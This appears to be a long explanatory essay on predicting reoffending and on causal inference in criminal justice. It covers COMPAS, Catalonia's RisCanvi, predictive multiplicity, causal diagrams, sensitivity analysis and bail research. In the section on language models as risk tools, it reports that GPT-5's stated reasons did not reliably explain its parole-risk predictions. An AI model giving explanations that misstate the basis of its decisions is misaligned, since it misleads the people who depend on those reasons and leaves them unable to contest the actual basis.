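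So calibration largely explains the gap in accuracy for violence. Lin and colleagues therefore also compared how well people and algorithms ranked defendants. Given only a few facts, people without feedback ranked defendants about as well as the statistical models did. The models did better than people when Lin and colleagues added ten more risk factors, including employment, education and substance use. In a sample of 1,954 people on probation, 9% of whom were incarcerated again, the half whom participants considered riskiest contained 58% of those incarcerated again, compared with the 50% expected in a random half. The figure was 74% for an established tool, the Level of Service Inventory–Revised, and 80% for Lin and colleagues' own model.

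The extra facts hardly changed their model's accuracy, because almost nobody's risk rose above 50% and the best yes-or-no guess was nearly always "no". They did improve how well the model ranked people by risk. The finding that two features are enough may therefore hold for COMPAS in Broward County, where the data contain little else, but facts about someone's life can sometimes help.

Scientific American reported that researchers from the earlier study disputed these results. The participants were again online workers, not judges, and all the added facts were relevant to reoffending. Real files also contain irrelevant and misleading details, which Lin and colleagues expect would hurt people's predictions more. On this evidence, a statistical tool probably ranks people better than someone reading a long file without help, but the sellers of a commercial tool have to prove that it beats a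 two-line formula.

### Limits on predicting people's lives

If COMPAS does little better than a simple formula, its method may be out of date. The Fragile Families Challenge tested whether more data and newer methods would improve predictions of other life outcomes. *Measuring the predictability of life outcomes with a scientific mass collaboration* (Salganik, Lundberg and colleagues, 2020) reported the results. The organisers gave 160 research teams detailed data on American families whom researchers had followed since the birth of a child. The teams built models to predict six later outcomes, and the organisers scored the models on families whose outcomes they had withheld.

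*The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* gives the base rates in the training data for the three yes-or-no outcomes. About 21% had experienced a layoff, 23% had taken job training and 6% had been through an eviction. With an outcome as rare as eviction, accuracy would have been a poor way to choose a winner. The organisers used a measure that compares each model with predicting the average for everyone:

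R² = 1 − (model's total squared error) / (total squared error from predicting the average)

An R² of 0 means that the model is no better than the average, and 1 means perfect prediction.

The best models weren't very accurate, and did only slightly better than a simple benchmark. The size of the errors depended strongly on which family a team was predicting and only weakly on its method. One would expect this if the data lacked the facts that made some families' lives turn out differently, in which case no algorithm could make up for the gap. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues (2024), in *The origins of unpredictability in life outcome prediction tasks*, later interviewed 40 families from the same study to find out why such outcomes are hard to predict.

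None of the three outcomes is an arrest, and criminal records may predict arrests better than survey answers predict evictions. The Challenge is still a reason to doubt a seller who promises that a more sophisticated algorithm will greatly improve predictions from the same kind of data.

Using a different kind of data, such as essays, may improve predictions. *Large language models predict cognition and education* found that language models could use essays by people born in Great Britain in 1958 to predict the writers' cognitive ability and education about as well as, or better than, genetic data or expert assessments.

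### Language models as risk tools

Most risk tools in criminal justice are still simple. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges' decisions, concludes that advanced machine learning seems to be rare in real assessments of crime risk, possibly because it is harder to understand. Pennsylvania's parole board was an exception. According to Chicago Booth's *Who Is Most Likely to Commit Another Crime?*, it began using machine-learning forecasts in 2013 and stopped in late 2019 over possible racial bias. The tool's designer called that concern a misinterpretation.

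Researchers have begun to test whether language models can predict reoffending. A language model has read so much about crime that it might make better predictions from the usual facts. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve Precision in Randomized Controlled Trials* (2026) tested this with data on the sentencing of defendants. The language model's predictions added nothing to what the recorded facts and a random forest trained on them already explained. None of those facts, not even criminal history, was a strong predictor in this data set, so the language model had little useful information to base its predictions on.

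Language models seem more useful when they are given text containing information that a table leaves out. *Recidivism Prediction, Peer Effect Estimation, and Prediction-Powered Inference with LLM Text Measures* (2025) used them to measure features of the language in written exchanges at a low-security correctional facility. These measurements strongly predicted reoffending, while the few standard facts available about residents predicted it only weakly.

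Laqueur and Copus (2026), in *Computational Clinical Judgment*, gave seven language models the transcripts of 113 parole hearings and asked them to assess the risk of rearrest. Laqueur is a researcher at the University of California, Davis, and Copus is a law professor at the University of Missouri-Kansas City. They compared the language models with the standard approach, a machine-learning model trained on 4,000 cases with 91 facts from administrative records. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had not been trained on arrest outcomes for the task but made better predictions than the machine-learning model.

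The comparison doesn't show how much of any difference in accuracy comes from the language model and how much from the information it was given. A hearing transcript contains a prisoner's own account of the crime, their plans and their answers to hostile questions, which the 91 facts may not include. A reasonable next step would be to give the statistical model some measurements taken from the transcripts.

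The sample is also small. If 34 of 113 people were rearrested, a measured AUC of 0.70 would have a margin of error of about 0.11 either way. Comparing two tools on the same people is somewhat more precise, but a parole board should want a much larger test that also includes newer models before relying on the result.

Laqueur and Copus also found that the reasons GPT-5 gave did not reliably explain its predictions. If a model's stated reason is a prisoner's lack of remorse but its prediction depended on something else, a lawyer could disprove it without addressing the actual basis for the prediction. With a formula such as RisCanvi's, anyone who has the weights can at least work out which facts raised the score.

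### Michigan's 30%

Michigan planned to begin testing a new system for classifying prisoners on December 1, 2026, at selected men's prisons. *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior* (Cartwright, 2026) reports that the state developed it with Recidiviz, a non-profit technology organisation. The system is meant to predict violence inside prison, not reoffending after release. The result can affect a prisoner's security level, which in turn affects their freedom of movement and access to education and training.

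The state expects the system to predict violence about 30% more accurately, because it uses continually updated data instead of information collected at scheduled reviews. That is a plausible source of improvement, since a fight last week may be more informative than a form from last year. But the announcement didn't explain how officials calculated the figure, and without the method, it could mean several things. Suppose the old system had an AUC of 0.60. Then "30% better" could mean:

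- 0.78, if the whole AUC rose by 30%
- 0.72, if the new system closed 30% of the gap to perfect ranking
- 0.63, if its advantage over guessing grew by 30%

The figure might refer to a measure other than AUC, such as precision. If the old system's precision was 10%, a 30% improvement would bring it to 13%, and 87 of every 100 prisoners flagged as violent would still be false positives.

For others to check the claim, Michigan would have to publish what it counted as violence, how common that was, the measure it used, and results for both systems on the same prisoners, none of whom were in the training data. The test should also allow for the effects of security levels, since close supervision prevents some assaults and makes others easier to detect. The 30% should be judged the same way whether or not the classification tool is AI. Cartwright notes that the announcement didn't call it AI,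 although Recidiviz says that its wider platform uses AI.

Iowa has announced a more informative test of a parole tool. According to UNO's *Could an algorithm help solve prison overcrowding* (2025), researchers at the University of Nebraska Omaha and the University of Colorado Boulder will spend 12 months giving the parole board the tool's recommendations in a randomly chosen subset of cases. They can then compare the board's decisions, and later reoffending, with and without the recommendations.

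### When equally accurate models disagree

Even if a tool passes all of these tests, some of its predictions can look arbitrary. Several models may be about equally accurate overall but give different predictions for the same person, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. A prisoner whom one model rates as high risk could reasonably ask why the prison didn't choose a model that was about as accurate but rated them lower.

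Singh and Castillo measured how often this would happen in Catalonia. They first needed better data, because it is hard to work out who has reoffended. For example, someone may return to prison for a crime committed before their previous sentence, which shouldn't count. With specialists from the Catalan justice department, they turned the legal rules into a program that could label 17,542 releases between 2010 and 2019, about 17 times as many as in RisCanvi's training data. The program counts people as reoffending only if they return to prison, which avoids some of the problems with using rearrest as the measure.

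They then searched for simple scoring models that add up points for each of RisCanvi's 43 features, such as age at the first offence and level of education. They allowed only models in which progress in rehabilitation could never raise the score, and kept those that had similar accuracy and made similar errors across groups. This left 78 models. The points for individual features varied considerably from model to model, which is another reason not to read a model's weights as a list of causes.

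For a given prisoner, Singh and Castillo define self-consistency as the chance that two randomly chosen models make the same prediction. If r of K models predict a return to prison, then

self-consistency = 1 − r(K − r) / [K(K − 1)/2]

If one of the 78 models disagrees with the rest, the figure is 97%. If they split evenly, it is 49%.

Average agreement between the models was 91% for people released in 2019. All 78 models agreed about nearly 70% of these people, so the other 30% or so would receive different predictions from different models. Average agreement was still high because the models weren't evenly split on most of the disputed cases. On average, they disagreed about those cases as much as they would if 14 models predicted one outcome and 64 predicted the other.

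The Catalan models mostly made the same mistakes, and disagreed mainly about people whose scores were close to the threshold. They could have disagreed much more. If 78 models each got 35% of people wrong and their errors overlapped as little as possible, two models might agree only about 54% of the time. Earlier studies, including some with the COMPAS data, often found more disagreement. Singh and Castillo suggest that the extra requirements they set for their models may have reduced it.

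Castillo summed up their proposal in November 2026 as "In case of doubt, prefer the lower risk". Each prisoner receives the lowest score that any of the 78 models gives them, so the prison flags someone only if all the models would. The table applies Singh and Castillo's error rates to 1,000 people released from prison, of whom about 290 return. CatBoost is a more complex machine-learning method that an outside audit had recommended as a replacement for RisCanvi.

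| Model | Wrongly flagged | Returners missed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| RisCanvi | 37 | 244 | 56% |
| CatBoost | 331 | 35 | 44% |
| Single scoring model | 305 | 49 | 45% |
| Lowest risk of 78 models | 197 | 90 | 51% |

The lowest-risk policy is 71.2% accurate, almost the same as RisCanvi, but it identifies 69% of the people who return to prison, while RisCanvi identifies 16%. Compared with a typical single scoring model, it wrongly flags 108 fewer people but misses 41 more who return. Whether that is better depends on what the prison does with the flag. Singh and Castillo defend the policy for punitive decisions, where an overestimate harms the individual, and compare it to the legal principle of resolving doubt in the defendant's favour. They also argue that prisoners usually can't see the formula or find out that an equally good one would have given them a lower score, so the policy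 works like an automatic appeal. A prison deciding whom to offer a helpful course would have less reason to prefer the lowest score.

Part of the policy's success may be due to the training data. For releases from 2015 to 2018, Singh and Castillo could include people who had already returned to prison, but not those who had stayed out, because their five years weren't over. As a result, about 55% of the people in the training data had returned, compared with 29% in the test data. Models trained on such data will tend to predict too many returns, and always taking the lowest score counteracts this. Singh and Castillo acknowledge the effect, but point out that any model trained on recent releases will have the same gap in its data.

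The policy also depends on how many models someone builds. Adding a model can lower a prisoner's minimum score but never raise it, so a prison with 500 models would flag fewer people than one with 78, even if the extra models contained no new information. Raising the threshold of a single model would also reduce false positives but miss more returners. A prison service should test that simpler option first, though the results for prisoners near the new threshold would still depend on which model the service happened to choose.

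## Tracing what produces a correlation

Catalonia's RisCanvi tool includes a prisoner's level of education among its features. If less educated prisoners return to prison more often, the prison service might hope to lower the return rate by offering classes. Whether that would work depends on why education and reoffending correlate, which no test of accuracy can show. To find out, researchers usually start by drawing a diagram of what might cause what.

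### How to draw a causal diagram

1. Write down the feature and the outcome, for example "job" and "reoffending".
2. Add anything that might affect both, even if nobody has measured it.
3. Add the steps by which the feature might affect the outcome, and anything that decided who got into the data.
4. Draw an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Leaving out an arrow is a stronger claim than drawing one, because it means that there is no direct effect at all, while an arrow allows for an effect of any size.
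5. Check that no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point. If crime costs people their jobs and unemployment leads to crime, split them by date: an arrest in 2024, unemployment in 2025, another arrest in 2026.

Five patterns cover most cases.

| Pattern | Diagram | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cause | age → voting | Americans gain the right to vote at 18. |
| Reverse causation | churchgoing ← politics | Some people may leave a church because they dislike its politics. |
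| Confounder | religion ← home region → vote | Growing up in the American South may affect both a person's church and their party. |
| Mediator | conviction → unemployment → reoffending | Employers may turn away someone with a record, who then returns to crime. |
| Collider | churchgoing → voting ← interest in politics | Churchgoing and political interest may each make people more likely to vote. |

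Whether a cause counts as direct depends on which variables the diagram includes. If a diagram has an arrow from education straight to reoffending, adding "has a job" between them would turn part of that direct effect into an indirect one.

The mediator example comes from a debate about whether people reoffend because of problems such as addiction and unemployment or because of the justice system itself. *Conviction, Incarceration, and Recidivism* (Humphries, Ouss and colleagues, 2024) finds evidence from felony cases in Virginia that a conviction increases reoffending even when the sentence includes no prison or jail time. The criminal record could be responsible, for example by making it harder to find work.

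The first four patterns all make two things correlate in the whole population. A collider does so only when someone selects on it. Suppose half of 1,000 churchgoers and half of 1,000 other people are interested in politics, so the two traits are unrelated. In both groups, 90% of the interested people vote. Among uninterested people, 70% of churchgoers vote, but only 30% of the others do. A survey of the voters would include 800 churchgoers, 56% of them interested in politics, and 600 other people, 75% of them interested. Churchgoers would look less interested in politics than other people, although they aren't.

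### Jobs, addiction and reoffending

In an invented group of 800 people released from prison, half have a job. Among those with an addiction, 60% reoffend, compared with 20% of everyone else. Both rates are the same for people with and without a job.

| | Jobless | Employed |
|---|---|---|
| Addicted, reoffending | 180 of 300 (60%) | 60 of 100 (60%) |
| Not addicted, reoffending | 20 of 100 (20%) | 60 of 300 (20%) |
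| All, reoffending | 200 of 400 (50%) | 120 of 400 (30%) |

A model given only employment status would correctly predict that 50% of the jobless and 30% of the employed would reoffend. This 20-point gap comes from addiction, a confounder that makes people both less likely to have a job and more likely to reoffend, so finding work for all 400 jobless people would not prevent any of them from reoffending. A probation service that mistook the gap for the effect of having a job would expect to prevent 80 of them from reoffending.

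To remove its influence, researchers compare jobless and employed people who are alike in addiction, then average over the whole population. This is the adjustment formula:

P(reoffends if given x) = Σ P(reoffends | x, z) × P(z)

Here x is having a job or not, and z is being addicted or not. Half of the 800 people are addicted, so P(z) is 0.5 for each group:

- everyone jobless: 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%
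- everyone employed: 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 20% = 40%

The estimated effect of having a job is zero, which is correct. The raw comparison was wrong because three quarters of the jobless were addicted, compared with one quarter of the employed.

But the formula works only if the diagram is right. Suppose people instead became addicted because they lost their jobs. Addiction would then be a mediator, and with no other common causes the full 20 points would be the effect of joblessness. Someone who adjusted for addiction would again get zero, which would now be wrong. The table contains the same numbers in both cases, so no amount of such data could decide between them. A researcher would need to know something more, such as whether the addiction or the job loss came first.

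### Reading every coefficient as an effect

When there are many variables, researchers usually adjust by putting them all into one regression and print a table with a row for each variable. It is a mistake to read every row as an effect. The epidemiologists Daniel Westreich and Sander Greenland named this mistake the Table 2 fallacy in 2013, because medical papers often put such results in their second table.

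Suppose that a job does help a little, lowering reoffending by 10 points for addicted people and others alike. The reoffending rate is then 65% for addicted people without a job and 55% for those with one, compared with 25% and 15% for everyone else. A regression on both variables gives 10 points for a job and 40 points for addiction. The first number is correct for the effect of a job. The second understates the total effect of addiction, because addiction also makes people lose their jobs and the regression holds employment fixed. Three quarters of addicted people are jobless, so 62.5% of them reoffend, compared with 17.5% of the others. The total effect of addiction is therefore 45 points.

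Most models of reoffending use dozens of features, and researchers don't choose them to isolate the effect of any one. *Understanding and Predicting Recidivism in Latin America* applies six machine-learning methods to two decades of Argentine prison records and singles out economic offences and age at incarceration as predictors. But economic offences may predict reoffending only because they are more common among people who were poor before arrest and are still poor after release.

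Coefficients can also change drastically with the data. In *Pitfalls of Demographic Forecasts of US Elections*, Calvo, Pons and Shapiro (2024) fitted the same kind of model to the 2016 election twice, once with county data and once with a survey of individuals. The county model implied that turning every high-school graduate into a college graduate would have cut the Republican vote share by 56 percentage points, while the survey model implied a cut of 18. A degree can't have had both effects on the same electorate. The ecological fallacy may explain the higher figure, and even the lower one isn't necessarily an effect, because people who go to college already differ from those who don't.

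### When adjusting makes an estimate worse

Adjusting for common causes that came before the feature in question is safe, but adjusting for mediators or colliders can distort the result. Adjusting for every available variable, a common response to worries about confounding, risks including them.

*An Illustration of the Importance of Sensitivity Analyses in Criminal Justice Studies* discusses how race affects the use of force by police. An officer encounters someone, may stop them, and may then use force. Suppose officers encounter 1,000 black people and 1,000 others, and 100 in each group carry a weapon. The officers stop everyone who is armed, 40% of the unarmed black people, and 20% of the other unarmed people. They then use force on half of the armed people they stop and a tenth of the unarmed people they stop.

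| | Black people | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Encounters | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stops | 460 | 280 |
| Uses of force | 86 | 68 |
| Force per encounter | 8.6% | 6.8% |
| Force per stop | 19% | 24% |

Black people experience more force, but in data limited to stops, officers would appear to treat them more gently. Police records often contain only stops. A stop is a mediator between race and force, so restricting the data to stops hides the harm done by unjustified stops. It is also a collider, because race and carrying a weapon both affect who is stopped. A smaller share of the black people stopped are armed, which makes their rate of force look low. Adjusting for weapons as well would make the two groups' rates equal, but it would still hide the extra force.

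The usual safeguard, called the back-door criterion, requires researchers to adjust for enough variables to block every path that starts with an arrow into the cause, such as job ← addiction → reoffending. They must also not adjust for anything the cause affects. With some variables, researchers violate the criterion whether or not they adjust. For example, breaking prison rules may lengthen a prisoner's stay, but a longer stay also gives him more time to break rules. Rule-breaking is then both a confounder and a mediator for the effect of prison time. To separate these roles, researchers need records of when each violation happened.

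### Correlations that fail in new settings

A model that only forecasts can use a correlation whatever its cause, as long as the cause keeps working in the same way. In the 1990s, US researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could treat low-risk patients at home. Rich Caruana, a computer scientist on the project, later said that one of the models predicted a lower risk for patients with asthma. Asthma patients had in fact died less often, because hospitals tended to send them straight to intensive care.

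A diagram would show two paths from asthma to death from pneumonia. Asthma makes the pneumonia worse, but it also leads to intensive care, which makes survival more likely. Suppose 10% of patients without asthma die, and that asthma patients would die 20% of the time with ordinary care but only 5% of the time with intensive care. The model gives asthma patients a risk of 5%, lower than that of other patients, which is accurate as long as they get intensive care. If a hospital used the score to send them home, at least 20% of them would die. Testing the model on held-out patients from the same hospitals couldn't have revealed the danger, because they had received the same care. A low score for violence could be misleading in the same way if close supervision has kept someone out of trouble.

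The imaginary job programme would also make the model's forecasts inaccurate. Once all 800 people had jobs, 40% of people with jobs would reoffend, but a model trained on the old data would still predict 30%.

Calvo, Pons and Shapiro tested whether correlations between background and votes last from one election to the next. Pundits have often assumed so. A book of 1969 predicted a lasting Republican majority from population trends, and one of 2002 predicted a Democratic one. In a later version of the study, Calvo, Pons and Shapiro (2025) describe such a forecast as

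predicted Republican share = Σ (group's future share of voters) × (group's Republican share today)

A forecast of election results from voters' demographics can fail because groups grow or shrink unexpectedly, because their preferences change, or because the parties change what they offer. Researchers removed the first problem by using the true make-up of the voters in each future election. They fitted a logistic regression to survey data from one presidential election, using age, gender, race, income, education and type of area, and forecast the results up to five elections ahead. They repeated this for elections from 1952 to 2020.

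The forecasts were poor. One election ahead, they did about as well as assuming that the last result would repeat. Their root mean squared error, which gives large misses extra weight, was 22.1% larger than the error from predicting a 50–50 split every time. For scale, predicting 50–50 would have missed the official results from 1956 to 2020 by about 5.5 percentage points on this measure, so an error 22.1% larger would be about 6.7 points. Forecasts further ahead were no better.

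Within an election, the basic model fitted individual votes with 6.9% less error than a model with no features. Adding facts such as religion, occupation and marital status, and switching to random forests, increased this advantage to 18% but didn't improve forecasts of later elections. A test on held-out respondents from the same election, like Kim and Zilinsky's, would show the more elaborate model's advantage but not its failure to improve those forecasts.

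Calvo and colleagues give several reasons for the failure. The make-up of the electorate changes slowly, so it accounts for little of the swing between elections. Groups also change sides, as educated voters and white Southerners have done. Parties adapt their platforms too. In a standard economic model of two parties that care only about winning, both do this until each expects half the vote, whatever the size of the groups. Real parties have other aims as well, but the study found that American party platforms tended to move in the direction predicted from demographic change.

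The result is less damaging for predictions about individuals. The chance that a person with given characteristics votes Republican correlates highly from one election to the next, although the correlation fades with time. If every group moved five points towards the Democrats, a forecast of the total would be off by five points, but the ranking of voters from most to least Republican would stay the same. A 50–50 guess is also an unusually hard benchmark to beat in American presidential elections, because they have been close. In congressional elections, which one party dominated for decades, a 50–50 guess did worse than repeating the last result, which the demographic forecasts still didn't beat.

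Moving a model to a new place carries a similar risk. Hospitals across the United States used a model from the software company Epic to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Liu and colleagues report that, in an outside test, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alert for 18% of all patients. They warn that buyers often can't rely on a vendor's accuracy figures.

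Such failures are one reason to want models built on causes. *Causal Regularization* (2019) notes a growing belief that predictions carry over to new settings only if they come from causal models. But causal relations change too. A job might reduce reoffending in a city with steady factory work and have no effect in one where the only jobs are a few hours of night shifts. If prison deters first offenders but not repeat offenders, its average effect depends on how many of each a court sees. Knowing exactly why graduates voted as they did in 1960 would not have been enough to forecast their votes in 2020, because the parties had changed.

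A causal account is still more useful because it shows which changes to watch for. A doctor who knows that asthma patients have a low death rate because they receive intensive care knows not to send them home, while someone who knows only the correlation finds this out when patients start to die.

### Estimating the effect of prison

Shirvaikar and Lakshminarayan wanted to study the causes of reoffending instead of predicting who would reoffend, and the two versions of their paper show how hard it is to move from prediction to causes. The early version, *Social Determinants of Recidivism* (2020), used data from four US states to look for social factors that could serve as "levers" to prevent reoffending. For North Carolina, they sorted 10,357 people into six groups, each made up of people with similar characteristics, then ran a logistic regression on 13 features within each group. Years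 of schooling were statistically significant in two groups of mostly younger people, and the paper suggested that helping such people stay in school could reduce reoffending.

This is the Table 2 fallacy. The schooling results also passed only a lenient test, which a worthless feature has about an 11% chance of passing in two or more of the six groups. The regressions included both time in prison and violations of prison rules, and the violations may partly result from time in prison. Shirvaikar and Lakshminarayan did question whether a long prison record was a cause of reoffending or a result of being caught in a cycle of arrests, and they warned against treating their results as definitive.

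The final version, which appeared in 2024 as *Rethinking recidivism through a causal lens*, asks a narrower question: does more time in prison make people more or less likely to reoffend? It uses only the North Carolina data, which date from 1978 and 1980. The researchers drew a causal diagram and adjusted for the variables that it identified as confounders. They also used double machine learning, which works as follows:

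1. Train a model to predict each person's time in prison, T, from the confounders.
2. Train another to predict reoffending, Y, from the same confounders.
3. Subtract each prediction from what really happened. Someone who served 14 months when the model expected 10 has four months left over.
4. Check whether people with more leftover prison time also have more leftover reoffending.

In its simplest form, the estimated effect is

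Σ (T − T̂)(Y − Ŷ) / Σ (T − T̂)²

where the hats mark predictions, made for people outside the training data. The method allows confounders to have complicated effects without the researcher having to specify them.

Shirvaikar and Lakshminarayan found that longer prison time made people more likely to reoffend, and cautioned against applying this beyond their data. The estimate mainly assumes that similar people served different lengths of time, so that they can be compared, and that the data include every important confounder. If judges gave longer sentences to people who seemed dangerous in ways that nobody recorded, prison would look more harmful than it was.

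Other studies disagree about how time in prison affects reoffending. *Recidivism and Time Served in Prison* (Mears, Cochran and colleagues, 2016) adjusted for recorded differences among 90,423 people released in Florida. It found that more time served increased reoffending at first, reduced it after about a year, and made no difference after about two years. Estimates beyond five years were uncertain. Abt Associates' *The Relationship between Prison Length of Stay and Recidivism* used a regression discontinuity design, which compares people just on either side of a cutoff in sentencing rules. These people are nearly alike but face different sentences, so the comparison depends less on recording every confounder. The study found that longer terms did not increase reoffending and might reduce it.

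*Heterogeneous Impacts of Sentencing Decisions* examines cases on the borderline between prison and a milder sentence. Prison greatly reduced later reoffending among first offenders, but among repeat offenders it reduced offending only while they were in prison. By contrast, Das and Butts (2026) write in *Recidivism* that many studies have found that prison doesn't deter crime, including many in which it made people more likely to offend.

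Some of these results may be compatible, because they concern different people, places and sentence lengths. A first month in jail, for a man who would otherwise have kept his job, may not have the same effect as a sixth year. But given the disagreement, a court would be unwise to assume that a longer sentence will reform someone with a high risk score, or that it will make him worse.

Researchers have also studied causes that are easier to change. *Incremental Propensity Score Effects for Criminology* (Jacobs, 2023) estimated how rearrest would change if people were less likely to be homeless. The method multiplies each person's odds of homelessness by the same factor, because comparing a world where everyone has a home with one where nobody does would be unrealistic. Halving the odds, for example, takes someone from a 20% chance of homelessness to 11%. Large reductions in homelessness significantly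 lowered the estimated rearrest rate, while milder ones had smaller effects that were not statistically significant.

*Instrumental Variable Methods using Dynamic Interventions* (2018) finds evidence that visits in prison may reduce reoffending, possibly by a lot. Prisoners with visitors probably have closer families, which might itself keep them out of trouble, so the study uses the distance between prison and home as a source of variation in visits:

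distance → visits → reoffending

If distance affects reoffending only through visits, and nothing else affects both distance and reoffending, the difference in reoffending between prisoners held near home and those held far away shows the effect of visits. Either condition could fail. A prisoner held near home may find it easier to arrange a job for his release, or the prison service may send more dangerous men to a remote high-security prison.

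### What sensitivity analysis can rescue

Most of these studies could have missed a confounder. Sensitivity analysis asks how strong it would have to be to change the conclusion. In the simplest case, where the confounder has the same effect on everyone, the false part of a correlation is

bias = (confounder's effect on the outcome) × (difference in how common it is)

Suppose that nobody had recorded addiction in the first jobs example. It raises reoffending by 40 points and is 50 points more common among the jobless, so the bias is 0.40 × 0.50 = 20 points, the entire gap. A researcher who had never heard of addiction could still work out what it would take to explain the gap away:

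| Confounder raises reoffending by | How much more common it must be among the jobless |
|---|---|
| 15 points | Impossible |
| 25 points | 80 points |
| 40 points | 50 points |
| 80 points | 25 points |

A single confounder would have to raise reoffending by at least 20 points to account for the whole gap. The researcher can then judge whether such a strong confounder is likely to have been missed, perhaps by comparing its effect with those of measured variables such as age and criminal record. A large effect may survive this test, but a two-point effect rarely will, because a confounder that raises reoffending by 10 points and is 20 points more common in one group could produce it.

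Sometimes the result is a range instead of a single figure. Monnery, Wolff and Henneguelle (2019), in *Prison, Semi-Liberty and Recidivism*, studied 1,445 French offenders who were all eligible for semi-liberty, an alternative to ordinary imprisonment. The study had no variable, such as distance from home, that affected who got semi-liberty without otherwise affecting reoffending, so it adjusted for measurable differences and used sensitivity analysis to put bounds on the effect. *Sensitivity analysis for incremental effects* (2026) develops such checks for the kind of estimate Jacobs made, and applies them to the link between being a victim of crime and offending.

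Sensitivity analysis can't show whether the suspected confounder exists. In the jobs example, a researcher who thought a 40-point effect implausible would have concluded that the gap was real and been completely wrong. The usual calculations also assume that the rest of the diagram is right, so they won't fix an arrow that points the wrong way, an adjustment for a collider, or a label that records arrests instead of crimes.

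## Estimating what happens when someone acts on the prediction

Suppose a probation service has 100 places on a programme to prevent reoffending, and can offer them to either high-risk or medium-risk people. The figures below are invented.

| Who gets the 100 places | Reoffend without the programme | Reoffend with it | Prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk people | 60 | 58 | 2 |
| Medium-risk people | 35 | 20 | 15 |

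The service keeps two people from reoffending if it fills the places by risk, and 15 if it fills them by effect. A more accurate model wouldn't help, since the forecasts of 60% and 35% may already be exactly right. The service needs to know how much the programme changes each group's behaviour, which the forecasts don't measure.

Write Y(0) for whether someone reoffends without the programme and Y(1) for whether they reoffend with it. For people with features X,

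risk = average of Y(0), given X

effect = average of Y(0) − Y(1), given X

If places are limited and all offences count equally, the service prevents the most reoffending by choosing the people with the largest expected effects. Choosing the high-risk group would prevent as much harm if that group's offences were on average 7.5 times as harmful. Institutions may also have moral reasons to help the people in greatest need, even if others would benefit more. Liu and colleagues accept such reasons, but want institutions to state them openly instead of assuming that targeting by risk is efficient.

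In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) divide defendants into four types by how they would respond to cash bail, money they must deposit with the court to go free before trial.

| Type | Rearrest without cash bail? | Rearrest with cash bail? |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No |
| Preventable | Yes | No |
| Backlash | No | Yes |
| Hopeless | Yes | Yes |

A group's risk is its share of preventable people plus its share of hopeless ones. The effect of bail is the share of preventable people minus the share of backlash cases. A risk score therefore can't separate the people bail would deter from those it wouldn't. Even measuring the effect doesn't show how many people are helped and how many are harmed. In the probation example, the high-risk group's two-point improvement could mean that the programme helps two people in 100 and harms nobody, or that it helps 12 and harms ten.

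In practice, too, the people at highest risk are not always those whom an intervention helps most. *Heterogeneous Impacts of Sentencing Decisions* covers 70,581 felony cases in Chicago, and the lasting reductions in reoffending were among first offenders, whom most risk scores would rank below repeat offenders. Liu and colleagues describe a similar mismatch in an American programme for people on unemployment benefits. Officials scored claimants from 1 to 20 by how long they were likely to need benefits, and required those with high scores to use employment services. The model predicted duration better than earlier ones had, but its predictions were generally unrelated to how much the services helped.

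### How researchers measure an effect

The most direct method is a randomised trial, in which researchers assign people to the programme at random, follow everyone for the same period, and compare the groups. Random assignment means the groups should differ only by chance in age, addiction and other characteristics, including confounders nobody recorded. To find out whether the effect varies with risk, researchers compare treated and untreated people within each risk group.

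A trial measures the effect of whatever it randomises, such as a place on a job programme. If it instead randomises whether judges receive a risk score, it measures the effect of the score on their decisions and whatever follows from them. The score might change nothing even if the programme works, for example because judges ignore it.

Courts won't usually randomise detention, but where they assign cases to judges by chance, researchers can again compare strict judges with lenient ones, this time to measure what detention does. Suppose a strict and a lenient judge each see 1,000 similar defendants. The strict judge jails 500 before trial, and 540 of the 1,000 are later convicted. The lenient judge jails 300, and 510 are later convicted. The 200 additional detentions led to 30 additional convictions:

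effect of detention = (54% − 51%) / (50% − 30%) = 15 percentage points

The calculation assumes that the bail judge affects convictions only through detention. It also assumes, as before, that the strict judge would jail everyone the lenient judge would. The result applies only to defendants the two judges would disagree about.

*The Effects of Pre-Trial Detention on Conviction, Future Crime, and Employment* (Dobbie, Goldin and Yang, 2018) used this method in Philadelphia and Miami-Dade County. In Philadelphia, six bail judges worked rotating eight-hour shifts, so a defendant's judge depended on the time of arrest. Other judges handled the trials, which makes it more plausible that the bail judge influenced convictions only through the bail decision.

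They found that detention made conviction more likely, mainly because more defendants pleaded guilty. Related studies estimated the increase at 6.6 percentage points in Philadelphia and 7 to 13 points in New York City. Detention had no net effect on future crime, because the crime it prevented while defendants were in jail was offset by an increase later. It also reduced employment. Release raised a borderline defendant's chance of having any income from formal work three to four years after the bail hearing by 10.7 percentage points.

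Dobbie, Goldin and Yang added up the costs of jail, future crime, finding people who missed court, and lost earnings. They estimated that releasing one more borderline defendant produced a net benefit of $55,143 to $99,124. The estimate leaves out any crime that the threat of detention deters among the general public.

Policy changes also provide evidence. In Kentucky, a programme automatically released people arrested for low-level offences without requiring bail. Albright (2025), in *No Money Bail, No Problems?*, estimates that it reduced total hours in detention by 43%. The rate of missed court dates rose by 3.3 percentage points, and the rate of rearrest before trial rose by a statistically insignificant 0.7 points. Whether that is a good trade depends on a value judgement about how much a missed court date matters compared with time in jail.

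The evidence on prison after conviction is less consistent. Most studies that rely on the chance assignment of judges, or on cut-offs in sentencing rules, find that prison has little effect on later reoffending. *The impacts of incarceration on crime* (Roodman, 2017) reviews about three dozen studies for the Open Philanthropy Project. Roodman obtained or reconstructed the data and code for eight of them, found significant problems with the methods of seven, and substantially reinterpreted four. He estimates that, at the margins where American policy is typically made, imprisoning fewer people has no net effect on crime outside prison. The estimate is uncertain, but he considers the evidence that crime would fall at least as strong as the evidence that it would rise. The problems he found are also a reason not to base a sentencing policy on any one of these studies.

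### Letting an algorithm decide bail

The strongest case for prediction is a simulation in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018). Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues trained a model on a large set of arrests in New York City and simulated a court that jailed defendants in order of predicted risk. The simulated court could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people than the real judges did, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people without any increase in crime. The main analysis counted only failure to appear in court as crime, because New York law required judges to consider only that risk.

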